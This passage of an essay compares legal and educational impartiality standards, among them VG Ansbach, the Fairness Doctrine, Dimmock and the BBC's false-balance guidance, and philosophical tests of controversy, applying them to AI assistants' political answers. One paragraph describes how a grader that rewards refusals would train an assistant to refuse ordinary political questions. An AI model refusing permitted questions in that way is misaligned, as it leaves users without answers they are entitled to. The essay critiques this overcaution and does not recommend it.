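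Under VG Ansbach's *Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Rundfunkbeitragspflicht für Wohnungsinhaber* (2026), a Bavarian administrative court judgment, a court applying the test has to look at a period of at least two years, ending with the months on the disputed bill. Schumacher and Buttler trace this minimum to the two-year cycle for reviewing the fee. Anything before July 2018, when the Constitutional Court upheld the fee, does not count. To make the court investigate, a claimant will normally need an expert report that meets scientific standards.

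The man who sued in Ansbach submitted many complaints and studies. He objected to coverage of Covid and the war in Ukraine, to the guest lists of talk shows, and to a political magazine that had criticised the AfD most and the Greens least. The court answered that even a partisan programme proves little, since other public programmes can compensate for it. A University of Mainz study had found public news programmes "not necessarily" more diverse and balanced than private ones, but it covered nine news formats over three months. A study of reporting on Ukraine covered only two public evening news programmes over a similar period. Another study found that economic coverage fell short of an ideal, but the court pointed out that only a gross failure would meet the legal test. It dismissed the claim, and VG Regensburg dismissed another challenge a few weeks later (*Urteil v. 11.03.2026*, 2026).

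VG Ansbach also gave no weight to opinion polls or the number of programme complaints. Falling trust among audiences does not establish whether the programmes were balanced. Stray's approval test for AI answers, by contrast, measures fairness by people's own judgement. The advantage of the German rule is that a group can't put a broadcaster in breach merely by disliking it. But the claimant must find other evidence, and a scientific study of all public output over two years would cost far more than the fee.

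The claimant complained that the broadcasters held the relevant internal documents. The court replied that only their broadcasts mattered, not their guidelines and procedures, and that anyone could watch the broadcasts. On the same principle, an AI company could not prove its assistant impartial by publishing a behaviour specification. However, an assistant answers users in private, so outsiders can't see all of its output and have to test it with their own conversations.

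Courts can rule faster on narrower questions, such as a party's share of election coverage, which is much easier to establish than the balance of everything on air. Before the 2025 federal election, the party BSW demanded a place in one programme on the public broadcaster ARD. According to IRIS, a legal newsletter, the party lost because ARD had given it enough airtime in other formats.

Through a treaty in force since 1 December 2025, the states also created a Media Council to evaluate the whole public broadcasting system from outside, without waiting for a lawsuit. They did so because, as Politik & Kultur's *Die Qualität im Blick* explains, each broadcaster's supervisory board feels responsible for its own institution. Under the *MStV*, the council reports every two years, using current scientific standards. If it finds shortcomings, the broadcasters have to address them and discuss possible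 measures. The remedy is mild, but the council can identify problems far short of gross failure, and no fee-payer has to commission the research.

### The American Fairness Doctrine

The United States once enforced balance at each station through the Fairness Doctrine. From 1949, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, required stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Stations did not have to balance each programme or grant equal time, and they could usually choose the format and the speakers. A complainant had to name the issue and give grounds for believing that the station's overall programming had presented only one side. Separate rules gave people attacked on air a chance to reply.

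The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine and the reply rules in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). In 1964 a Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a book criticizing Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to respond, and the station refused. The court reasoned that far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government could require licensees to let others be heard. It put the public's interest in hearing different views above the licensee's interest in controlling what was aired. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the same court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, which need no frequency. AI assistants don't need one either, so the scarcity argument offers little support for imposing a similar rule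 on them.

In *Red Lion* (1969), broadcasters told the Supreme Court that the fairness doctrine would make them avoid controversy. A station that aired a strong opinion might have to give away time for a reply and pay lawyers to answer complaints, while avoiding the subject cost almost nothing. The Court called the danger speculative and said it would reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage. In theory, stations could not stay silent because the doctrine also required them to cover controversial issues, but the FCC rarely enforced that duty. In one rare case, in 1976, it ruled against a West Virginia station that had ignored strip mining, a major local issue.

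By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues, discouraged them from covering those issues. Its report that year relied heavily on broadcasters' accounts of programmes and political advertisements they had dropped or refused. These accounts are specific, but they came from companies that wanted the rule abolished. In 1987 Congress passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. That August the commission stopped enforcing the doctrine, in a case about a New York television station that had carried advertisements for a nuclear power plant. It argued that the doctrine discouraged speech and that the growing number of outlets had made it unnecessary.

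The best-known statistical evidence is from Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa, who reported in 1997 that the share of AM radio stations with news, talk or public-affairs formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. One would expect such a rise if the fairness doctrine had discouraged these programmes. But AM stations had other reasons to switch, because music was moving to FM in the same years and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. The figures also count only formats, so they don't measure whether listeners heard more than one side. The evidence makes a chilling effect plausible but doesn't establish its size.

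The same incentive is easy to recreate when training an assistant. If a grader marks down slanted answers and gives full marks to refusals, the model will learn to refuse, and a voter who asks about the minimum wage will get no answer. To avoid this, a developer also needs to penalise unnecessary refusals. The FCC was supposed to penalise broadcasters for unnecessary silence but mostly didn't.

Enforcement of the doctrine also depended on who complained, and why. In a 1976 book, the former CBS News president Fred Friendly reported that Democratic operatives in the 1960s had organised fairness complaints to put pressure on right-wing radio stations, and that Cook had worked with the party. The rule was neutral, but they could use it this way because each complaint cost a small station money whether or not it succeeded.

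### A climate film in English schools

English law requires political balance in schools. Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid partisan political activity by younger pupils and the promotion of partisan political views in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils are offered a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come to their attention at school. Both duties fall on the people who run schools rather than on individual teachers. These sections cover state schools maintained by local authorities, and similar rules apply to academies and independent schools.

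The leading case is *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education and Skills* (2007). Stewart Dimmock, a school governor in Kent, asked the High Court to stop the government from sending every state secondary school a copy of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film about climate change. Mr Justice Burton found that the film was broadly accurate about the science but promoted political views. He took "partisan" to mean one-sided. He also identified nine statements that went beyond mainstream scientific opinion, which he gauged mainly from the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. One was that melting ice could raise sea levels by up to seven metres in the near future.

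Schools could still show the film. Burton distinguished presenting partisan views from promoting them, since otherwise a history teacher could never show pupils a propaganda film. The difference depended on how the teacher used the material. During the case, the government revised the film's guidance notes so that teachers would point out the disputed statements and make clear where Gore was arguing politics. With those notes, the distribution was lawful. Burton read "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate, so teachers did not have to give sceptics equal time. Requiring equal time would have encouraged the false balance that critics have found in some climate journalism.

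The same distinction is useful for assistants. A user may ask an assistant to summarise a party manifesto or explain a campaign leaflet. The material is one-sided, but the assistant promotes it only if it adopts the claims as its own or hides that others dispute them. As with the film, a tester would need to see the framing as well as the content.

In February 2022 the Department for Education published *Political Impartiality in Schools*, which explains the existing duties without adding to them. Under this guidance, schools don't need to balance the science of climate change with unsupported claims that humans are not causing it, although what to do about it may be a political issue. Teachers should be clear that racism is unacceptable, but a campaign group's specific demands may be partisan. Many lessons move between settled and political questions within a few minutes, so teachers still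 have to judge which kind a pupil is asking. A parent who disagrees complains first to the school and can then complain to the department.

### How much output to judge

All four systems leave room for context, and each names somebody who decides. They differ most in how much output that person looks at.

| System | Output judged | Allowance for context | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's Code | One programme, or a linked series | Subject, type of programme, audience expectations, signposting | Ofcom, subject to the courts |
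| German fee test | All public broadcasting over at least two years | Broadcasters' freedom to plan programmes | Administrative courts, which refer a gross failure to the Constitutional Court |
| Fairness Doctrine | One station's overall programming on an issue | The station's reasonable choice of format and speakers | The FCC, subject to the courts |
| English school law | How a school presents a political issue | What is reasonably practicable | Heads, governors and local authorities, then ministers or the courts |

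Judging impartiality across a large body of output protects free expression, because a broadcaster can air a fierce polemic without including a reply in the same programme. It also makes a breach extremely hard to prove, as the claimant in Ansbach found. Enforcement is feasible when each programme is judged separately, but broadcasters then face pressure to include every side in each one. Under the strictest version of this single-programme standard, an assistant asked for a trade-union slogan would always have to add the employers' case.

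Ofcom's linked series is a better model for assistants than either extreme, because impartiality then depends on whether the same audience has a real chance to encounter the other side. For an assistant, the closest equivalent is what one user sees over a conversation. The first answer could focus on what the user asked about, and later answers could supply the opposing case. But the user may leave after the first answer, so it can't omit anything important. Testing the model's answers as a whole would still be necessary, since researchers found the pattern in the Danish party recommendations only by comparing many of them.

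The journalistic norms that Tanjev Schultz proposes in Bürger & Staat as additions to the Consensus, such as the ban on destructiveness, may be good advice for teachers, but an outside body would find them much harder to enforce than a duty to include opposing views. Ofcom could rule against GB News without deciding what Britain's asylum policy should be. A regulator enforcing a ban on destructiveness would have to decide when criticism of a government becomes destructive, and Friendly's account of the 1960s suggests that people in power would try to influence that decision.

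## Who decides what counts as controversial?

Ofcom had to decide that immigration policy was a major political controversy before it could rule against Martin Daubney's programme. Mr Justice Burton had to separate Al Gore's science from his politics before he could say what balance required. Teachers applying the controversy requirement must also first decide what is controversial, and Wehling gave them no test for doing so. A teacher who decides wrongly may present a known fact as open to debate, or teach one answer to an open question as settled.

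Philosophers of education call teaching directive when the teacher intends to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and non-directive when she wants them to understand the claim but does not try to persuade them either way. The usual view is that controversial questions call for non-directive teaching. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to identify these questions, and have proposed behavioural, epistemic and political tests.

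### The behavioural test

Charles Bailey argued in 1971 that controversy is a "social fact", as Bertucio (2016) recounts in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*. Under this behavioural test, a question is controversial if people in fact disagree about it. Anyone can apply the test, whatever their politics, by checking a poll or a week's newspapers for disagreement.

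Treating a question as controversial whenever people disagree about it "lets in too much", in the words of Aldridge's *Reading Task*, a student guide to an article by the philosopher Michael Hand. The shape of the earth would be controversial because some people think it is flat. Petrovic (2016) points out in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* that the Holocaust would be controversial too, because some people deny it. Schools have made this mistake. Bertucio mentions a 2014 case in which Californian eighth-graders had to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda invented for gain. The education magazine Tes describes a school principal who said he let students and parents "make decisions about it accordingly". Petrovic also asks how many people must disagree before a question counts as controversial. Any threshold would reward people who can organise or pay for disagreement.

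Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied American high-school classes, offer the best reply. They argue that pupils will soon be voters, so schools should prepare them for political debates as they actually happen, irrational positions included. This is a good reason to discuss such positions in class, but a weaker reason for the teacher to stay neutral about them. A class can study why people deny the Holocaust without pretending that the deniers may be right.

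### The epistemic test

In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed that a question is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". By reason he meant the public knowledge and methods of checking it that exist at a given time. A question can therefore stop being controversial as knowledge grows. For example, people could once reasonably dispute what the far side of the moon looked like.

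Hand defended this epistemic test in 2008 with arguments that Tillson (2017) sets out and rejects in *When to teach for belief*. One argument is that teachers who stay neutral whenever people disagree suggest to pupils that consensus, rather than evidence, justifies belief. Warnick and Smith, who criticise the test, reply that pupils need not draw that conclusion. A maths teacher who sets a problem and withholds the answer does not make pupils think it has no answer.

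Hand also argues that if reasonable people reject a belief, teachers can instil it only by non-rational means, which would be indoctrination. But a teacher may have a good argument for a view that another reasonable person still rejects. Tillson therefore defends the test on different grounds, for claims where mistakes would do serious harm, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer. Since most teachers know such things only at second hand, he wants them to rely on agreement among experts. An assistant that has learned economics from text is in much the same position.

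It is harder to say who decides what is contrary to reason. David Archard objected that sincere, careful people can disagree, perhaps forever, about which reasons are good. Bertucio likes the test in theory but thinks that in practice the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will decide, which would make it the same as the behavioural test. Dearden himself worried that the answer might depend on who could enforce a view. Hand replied that careful reasoners are not normally confused and have agreed on important questions in most areas of life. In *Revisited* (2025), he surveys the objections made since and still defends the test.

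His reply works better for factual questions than for moral ones, where Bertucio can point to abortion, euthanasia and torture. But the test may still classify many questions even if it can't classify all of them. Dearden found it reassuring that people who disagree about a question often agree that it is controversial.

### The political test

Petrovic has defended versions of a political test, under which a question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy don't settle it. Basic rights rule out racial segregation, however many people favour it, but they don't determine the top rate of income tax. The test lets a teacher appeal to a constitution rather than her own judgement, much like the German educators who cite Article 1 of the Basic Law.

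Hand's best objection to the political test is that schools rightly encourage healthy eating, even though what people eat is a private matter and a liberal state should not force them to eat well. The line between public and private limits what a state may compel, and Hand thinks the test's defenders have confused teaching with compulsion. He adds that philosophers disagree about what the public values imply.

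The usual reply is that state schooling exercises public power, so what it teaches must be acceptable to all politically reasonable citizens. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this position either has absurd consequences or can avoid them only by undermining itself. The usual reply is also weaker when applied to AI assistants, because nobody has to use one.

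The political test also helps little with questions of fact. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel finds that both the behavioural and political tests fail for conspiracy theories. He considers the epistemic test necessary but not sufficient for these theories, because they also raise social and personal difficulties.

| Question | Behavioural test | Epistemic test | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
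| Did the Holocaust happen? | Open, because some people deny it | Settled | Unsuited to questions of fact |
| Should people eat healthily? | Open wherever people object | Settled | Open, as a private matter |
| Would a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Open | Open while competent studies disagree | Unsuited to questions of fact |
| Should the minimum wage rise? | Open | Open | Open |

The epistemic test gives the most sensible answers about facts. When someone attacks basic rights, the political test gives a teacher a firmer basis for judgment than counting how many people hold each view. For most ordinary policy disputes, the choice of test makes no difference.

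### How questions open and close

In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, Hess draws two distinctions that teachers often confuse. The first is between empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, and policy questions, which concern what people should do. The second is between settled questions, where there is broad agreement that a particular answer is well warranted, and open questions, which are matters of live controversy. Both empirical and policy questions can be either settled or open. For example, whether humans are causing climate change is a settled empirical question, while how to respond to it is an open policy question.

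Questions can also shift between open and closed, and Hess calls those in transition "tipping". Saint Louis University's teaching guide, *Approaches to political discussion in the classroom*, gives the legalisation of sports gambling as an example of a tipping question and interracial marriage as an example of a closed one. The guide warns that calling a tipping question either open or closed may derail the discussion, because students will dispute the label. The teachers Hess and McAvoy studied had this difficulty with same-sex marriage. Several wanted to teach it as closed and compared opposition to it with racism. Bertucio says that opponents of same-sex marriage would see that decision as another move in the conflict.

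New evidence can change whether a question counts as controversial. Hand's example in *In defence of rational moral education* (2019) is whether parents may smack their children. He treats this as controversial partly because nobody has established that smacking fails to teach children anything. A critic, Doret de Ruyter, cited a research review that she thought had established this. Hand replied that the review described psychologists as divided, but he accepted that better evidence could settle the question without damaging his theory.

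Other questions close because people's values change, and some reopen. Hess said in the same interview that Americans were again debating questions she had thought settled. Closing a question isn't always progress, either. Petrovic describes work by Richard Hartsell and Susan Harden, who consider the apparent absence of controversy over the resegregation of American schools a step backwards. A teacher who decided what was controversial by looking at current debate would have missed the problem. The Frankfurt Declaration makes a similar complaint about excluded voices.

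### False balance and the BBC

The BBC's coverage of climate change shows that an organisation can accept a label and still find it hard to act on. In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the corporation, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to review the BBC's science coverage. The *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) was mostly complimentary. Researchers at Imperial College London had examined alternate weeks of output from the summers of 2009 and 2010, four or eight weeks in total depending on how the published summary is read, and found no significant factual errors.

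The problem was therefore weight rather than accuracy. Jones found that programme-makers applied the impartiality guidelines in an "over-rigid" way that gave marginal opinion too much attention. He cited past coverage of the MMR vaccine, and more recent coverage of genetically modified crops and climate change. Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC's coverage* reports that he called the climate coverage a "microcosm of false balance" because it suggested there were two equally valid views on whether the climate was changing.

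The Trust agreed that opinion and evidence should not get equal weight. But it did not want to exclude critics, and it quoted Jones's remark that "the expert is sometimes wrong". The BBC promised a science editor, seminars with scientists and online training. It had added "due weight" to its guidelines in 2010. Yet in March 2014 Jones accused BBC News of ignoring his findings and repeating its mistakes (Ponsford, *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management*, 2014). IRIS records that a listener complained that year about a radio discussion between an eminent climate scientist and Lord Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent climate sceptic. In August 2017 Lawson made false claims on the same programme, *Today*, and Ofcom later found that the BBC had not challenged him enough.

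In September 2018 the BBC sent its journalists a four-page guide to climate coverage, which Hickman (2018) published in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. The BBC admitted in the guide that it got the subject wrong "too often". The guide told journalists that they did not need a denier for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny a football result. Deniers could still appear occasionally if a knowledgeable interviewer challenged them, and the guide recommended including sceptics in debates about the speed of future change or about government policy. It also warned against overstating the science. Reporters could say that climate change makes a kind of flood more likely, but they needed more evidence to say that it caused a particular flood.

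The BBC's *Section 2 Impartiality*, part of its 2025 guidelines, now contains the general rule that views with less evidence behind them don't need similar prominence, and that "false equivalence does not achieve impartiality". WWF-UK welcomed this wording in the draft but objected to the inclusion of "the extent of climate change" as a contested issue. The BBC and WWF-UK could both be right, because the phrase covers measured warming as well as forecasts for 2100.

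The BBC already had a rule about due weight when it broadcast both Lawson interviews. In 2018 it added a decision about how to cover climate change, with examples of which questions were settled and which were still open. A developer would probably need to make similar decisions about specific subjects, since a model trained only to "avoid false balance" would still have to work out which questions the rule covers.

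It also helps to ask who disagrees. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as summarised by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes in which much of the public disagrees with experts from disputes among the experts themselves. An assistant can report the first kind by stating what the experts have found and explaining why many people doubt it, but in the second kind there is no agreed finding to report.

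### Views that reject the constitutional order

The tests for what counts as controversial give different results for a party that wants to abolish free elections. Under the behavioural test, abolition becomes an open question once enough people vote for the party. Under the political test, the question is closed from the start. It is also closed under the epistemic test, unless somebody can make a reasonable case for ending elections.

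But "rejecting the constitutional order" is too broad a test for which questions to treat as closed. British republicans want to abolish the monarchy, and no one concludes that broadcasters must treat republicanism as beyond discussion. Electing Germany's federal president by popular vote would require amending the Basic Law, and Wehling considered even substantial changes to that law legitimate. The Basic Law puts only a few principles beyond amendment, including human dignity and democracy. A more workable test would distinguish proposals that voters could later reverse from proposals that would take away some people's equal rights or everyone's chance to reverse the change.

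The line should also apply to claims rather than parties. In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the central aim of the far-right NPD, abolishing the free democratic order, was unconstitutional, but declined to ban the party because it had no realistic prospect of success. In May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist, then suspended the classification within a week while the party challenged it in court. An assistant that sorted views by party would have had to change how it treated the AfD's pension policy twice that week.

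An assistant can treat a question as closed and still discuss it. A voter may need to know what an extremist party proposes, and the assistant can explain that accurately without presenting the abolition of rights as a reasonable option. When Kappan asked Hess whether teachers should exclude views such as those of Nazis, she talked mainly about civility, for example banning insults and epithets. Such rules are easier to enforce than a list of forbidden opinions, but they don't help with a polite proposal to disenfranchise a minority.

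### Sorting the minimum-wage question

Before an assistant can answer a question well, it has to decide whether the question involves a settled fact, a disputed fact, a dispute over values, or a mixture. "Should the minimum wage rise?" is a mixture, and treating it as only a question of fact or only a question of values would mislead the voter who asks.

The disputed factual question about the minimum wage is how raising it affects employment. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states and found no sign that the rise had reduced employment. David Neumark and William Wascher later studied the same rise using payroll records and found that it had. Later studies have covered many more places with better methods, and economists still disagree, though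 mostly about whether moderate rises eliminate few jobs or none. The effects of a very large rise are harder to predict because there are fewer past cases.

Whether a minimum wage rise is fair is a dispute about values. In 2021 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Even if both figures were exactly right, one voter could favour the rise because full-time work should keep people out of poverty, and another could oppose it because the people who lose their jobs are worse off than those who get the raise.

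A good answer would therefore tell the voter what studies have found about minimum wage rises of roughly the proposed size, how certain the findings are, and which values divide people who accept them. Many users will make this harder by asking questions that treat a disputed fact as settled. If someone asks "why does the minimum wage destroy jobs?", the assistant has to notice the assumption before it starts listing reasons.

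### The same question in another country or year

Whether an issue should be labelled controversial depends on where and when someone asks. Britain's Conservatives opposed a national minimum wage when Labour introduced it in the late 1990s, and dropped their opposition in 2000. Since then the main parties have argued about its level rather than its existence. Germany had no general statutory minimum wage until 2015.

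In Denmark and Sweden, which have no statutory minimum wage, many trade unions oppose introducing one because they want to set pay through collective bargaining. An assistant that had learned the American debate might tell a Danish voter that unions support a legal minimum and employers resist it, misstating the position of many unions. The BBC's guidelines address a smaller version of this problem by requiring programmes to take account of the different political cultures within the United Kingdom, including places where the main strands of argument differ.

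A model's training text ends at some date, and an open question may become settled, or a settled one open, after that. Web search can supply newer facts, but a recent article does not usually include a notice that a question's status has changed. Country matters less for most empirical questions. Warming has the same causes in Texas and in Denmark, even if many more people dispute them in one place, so an assistant that followed local opinion on this would be applying the behavioural test to a question of fact.

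### How models treat settled and contested claims

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models web pages that supported opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models responded mostly to how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references. A model that weighs evidence this way could mistake a campaign page that closely matches the question for one side of a real scientific dispute.

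Training for truthfulness can also have political effects. Suyash Fulay and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), trained reward models, which score answers during a language model's training, on datasets meant to reward true statements. When these reward models scored political statements, they tended to give higher scores to left-leaning ones. The datasets may have carried political associations, so the result does not show that the truth leans left. But a developer who trains a model on settled facts should check whether it has also begun to treat disputes over values as settled.

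Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so their methods are more useful now than their scores.

### A labelling test

Dearden's observation that opponents often agree on what is controversial suggests a way to test an assistant. Researchers would collect several hundred political questions that people in one country have asked, and recruit equal numbers of raters from the left and the right. Before seeing any answers, each rater would label every question as a matter of settled fact, disputed fact, disputed values or a mixture. The researchers would keep a question only if, say, three quarters of the raters on each side chose the same label.

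Other graders, who have not seen those labels, would then record how the assistant treated each question. They would need observable signs, and Tillson suggests some for teachers, such as marking an answer wrong, nodding, or saying "certainly" instead of "I believe". With an assistant, graders could check whether it states a claim in its own voice or attributes it to one side, and whether it corrects a user who denies the claim.

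Suppose 180 questions remain, of which 60 are settled facts and 120 are open in some way. If the assistant presents six of the settled facts as open, its rate of false balance is 10%. If it gives one answer as correct for twelve of the open questions, its rate of premature closure is also 10%. Researchers need both rates, because an assistant could avoid every premature closure by hedging about everything. They should also record which side the closures favour, because twelve that all favour the left would be much more worrying than twelve that were evenly split.

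Raters judge the question in advance, so they can't mark down an accurate answer they dislike, as they can in Stray's approval test. But the test still depends on agreement between political opponents, so it has the same weakness as the behavioural test. If enough raters on one side deny that humans are warming the climate, that question drops out, and the researchers lose the case that the BBC got wrong. They could add a separate set of factual questions, labelled using expert assessments such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Somebody would then have to choose the experts, which is easier for climate science than for labour economics.

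Raters on both sides can make the same mistake, or overlook a dispute that matters mainly to people neither side represents. An assistant can also correctly classify a question as controversial and still give a one-sided answer.

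## Should a teacher or an assistant state its own view?

A teacher may correctly judge that the minimum wage is an open question and present both sides fairly, and a pupil may still ask what she thinks. Wehling considered the teacher's opinion relatively uninteresting by that stage of a lesson, but a pupil who asks evidently wants to know it. Users also ask assistants for their opinions. Educators have argued since the 1960s over whether the teacher should answer.

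### Stenhouse's neutral chairman

The best-known experiment in having teachers withhold their own views was the Humanities Curriculum Project, which Lawrence Stenhouse directed in England from 1967 to 1972. It produced materials for pupils aged 14 to 16 to discuss subjects such as war, poverty and the family. Stenhouse's team held that a teacher in a democracy should not promote her own view on such issues, and should act as a "neutral chairman".

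The project's evaluator, Barry MacDonald (1975), described the chairman's role in *Safari Profiles*. Pupils sat in a circle and interpreted a pack of evidence together. The chairman listened, summarised, brought in new evidence, tolerated silence and kept the group from agreeing too early. He remained responsible for the quality of the discussion. He also invited pupils to comment on his performance, so they could tell him if he was steering them.

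Thirty-six schools tried the method, and MacDonald said the results ranged from "dismal failure to spectacular success". Tests suggested that pupils of trained teachers gained in language skills and self-esteem, but he called the testing seriously flawed. Such gains also don't show that the chairman's silence protected anyone's independent judgement. Critics on the left called the project bourgeois indoctrination, while those on the right called it a dangerous revolution.

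An assistant could copy most of this behaviour, but Stenhouse's chairman protected disagreements that a group of pupils supplied, and an assistant has no such group. A voter alone with an assistant hears only the arguments the assistant generates, so the assistant has to make both the employers' case and the unions' case, and withholding a verdict does much less to keep the discussion open than it did in the classroom.

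### Kelly's four roles

Thomas Kelly (1986), in *Discussing Controversial Issues*, compared four roles a teacher could adopt. Each has an equivalent for an assistant.

| Role | What the teacher does | What an assistant would do if asked about the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive neutrality | Keeps controversial issues out of class | Decline to discuss it |
| Exclusive partiality | Teaches one answer as correct | Argue for one side and neglect the other |
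| Neutral impartiality | Leads a fair discussion and keeps her own view private | Set out both cases without a verdict |
| Committed impartiality | States her view and ensures that competing views get a fair hearing | Set out both cases, say which seems stronger, and invite objections |

Kelly considered committed impartiality the most defensible position. The case for it rests on the difference between neutrality and impartiality. The EdCan Network, a Canadian education organisation, restates his point that a teacher can say nothing about her beliefs and still steer a class through framing, emphasis and choice of material. *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure* (Journell, 2016) adds that a teacher who states a view tolerantly gives pupils practice in disagreeing with someone in authority.

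In *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion*, twelve teachers in a rural American county responded to Kelly's argument. Most preferred instead to be impartial facilitators, without sharing their own positions. They doubted that they could count on the tolerant atmosphere his approach depends on.

### What students noticed

The largest body of classroom evidence comes from Hess and McAvoy's *The Political Classroom*. Between 2005 and 2009 they studied about 1,000 students in 35 classes at 21 schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. They gave students questionnaires before and after the course, observed lessons, interviewed teachers and more than 200 students, and telephoned some students after they had left school.

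The teachers split evenly on whether sharing their views was appropriate. Those against it worried that students would adopt the teacher's view, or pretend to in order to get a better grade. Of the 518 students surveyed, 79% thought it was fine for teachers to share opinions, though they objected to teachers who "push" or "preach". About 77% did not expect to adopt their teacher's view. The other 23% were more likely to come from poorer families and to know little about politics. Yet 41% of students suspected that other students would change their minds. People often think others are easier to influence than themselves, so neither figure measures actual influence.

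Hess and McAvoy found no evidence that classes drifted towards their teacher's ideology, though in politically like-minded schools most students already agreed with the teacher when the course began, which left little room for drift. Withholding views also had some advantages. Students whose teachers did so were more likely to feel responsible for taking part, and some enjoyed having to work issues out for themselves.

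Students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher was sharing views. McAvoy (2017), in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, attributes some of this confusion to "political seepage". Her example is an economics teacher who says in a lecture that every indicator shows the economy improved under President Obama, and that anyone who says otherwise doesn't know what they are talking about. The teacher believes she is stating a fact, and some students take it as one, but Republican students may hear bias.

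Journell tested how well students detect such leanings. He observed a civics teacher who claimed to be neutral during the 2012 election but regularly showed a preference for Obama's policies. Afterwards he asked 26 students whom the teacher had voted for. Eleven correctly named Obama and pointed to things the teacher had said, eight named Obama but could give no evidence, four named Mitt Romney, and three had no idea. Journell concludes that students who miss the signs may accept a teacher's opinions as fact. That is plausible, but he asked the students about the teacher's vote, not about what they had come to believe.

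In an earlier study he followed two teachers who openly said whom they supported in the 2008 election, and neither class moved towards its teacher's views. One teacher insulted Republicans so freely that a conservative student said it had made him more of a Republican. Two classes is a very small sample, and no one in any of this research randomly assigned teachers to share their views or stay silent.

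In an experiment reported in *Americans’ Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools*, Torres (2026) gave 537 American adults a story about a teacher who tells his class whom he supported for president, and varied the candidate. Among Democrats and Republicans, 55% disapproved when the teacher backed the other party's candidate and 35% when he backed their own. Yet most respondents had said that schools should not promote political views. If users judge assistants in the same way, complaints about a stated opinion will mostly depend on which side the assistant took, so a developer could not treat a lack of complaints from one party as evidence of fairness.

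### Candour and authority

The argument for disclosure is that listeners can discount a bias they know about. Journell compares a teacher who discloses a view to a cable news channel with a well-known political leaning, whose informed viewers look elsewhere for the other side. Similarly, if an assistant said "I favour a higher minimum wage", a voter would know its leaning and could ask it for the strongest objections. Disclosure works this way only if the stated view matches the slant in the rest of the answer and the assistant would state the same view to somebody else.

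Those who favour reticence reply that a teacher's authority gives their opinion more weight than the reasons for it deserve. American high-school students don't report being that deferential. In a survey covered by Education Week's *This Is How ‘Woke’ Schools Really Are* (2025), only 17% of students called educators "very influential" on their political beliefs, and students rated family and social media as much more important. But people may not notice what has influenced them.

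McAvoy has a better example for judging assistants, a teacher who arrives at school in October 2016 wearing a Hillary Clinton badge. If her colleagues wear a variety of badges, hers is one message among many. If every teacher wears the same one, the school appears to have taken a side. A single model that gives the same opinion to millions of people is much closer to the school where all the badges match. But unlike a teacher, an assistant doesn't mark its users' essays, so they don't have to pretend to agree with it.

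The timing of an opinion also matters. In another of McAvoy's cases, students spend two weeks on gun laws before asking their teacher, Mr Ford, for his view. He declines, but McAvoy thinks he could justifiably have answered, because the students had already weighed the evidence and his view would have been one of several they knew. A voter who asks an assistant for its opinion in her first message has done none of that work. Even a developer that accepts Kelly's position could reasonably have the assistant first give her the arguments and ask what matters to her.

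### Does a model have a view to disclose?

A teacher who supports a higher minimum wage will usually still support it if a pupil phrases the question differently. In early work on language models, researchers often assumed that the models' views were just as stable. They gave models political quizzes designed for people and reported the resulting position as the model's politics.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) showed how fragile those results were. The Political Compass Test asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions and offers no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier papers that used the test on models forced the models to choose. When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to pick an option, all ten models they tested often failed to pick one, and several never or almost never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies,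 95% emphasised that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides.

The researchers then tried various ways of forcing an answer, including telling the model that the user would otherwise lose their job. The response varied with the type of pressure, the model and even small changes of wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions. But GPT-3.5 and the other model in that test, a version of Mistral, stayed in the economically left, socially libertarian quadrant throughout.

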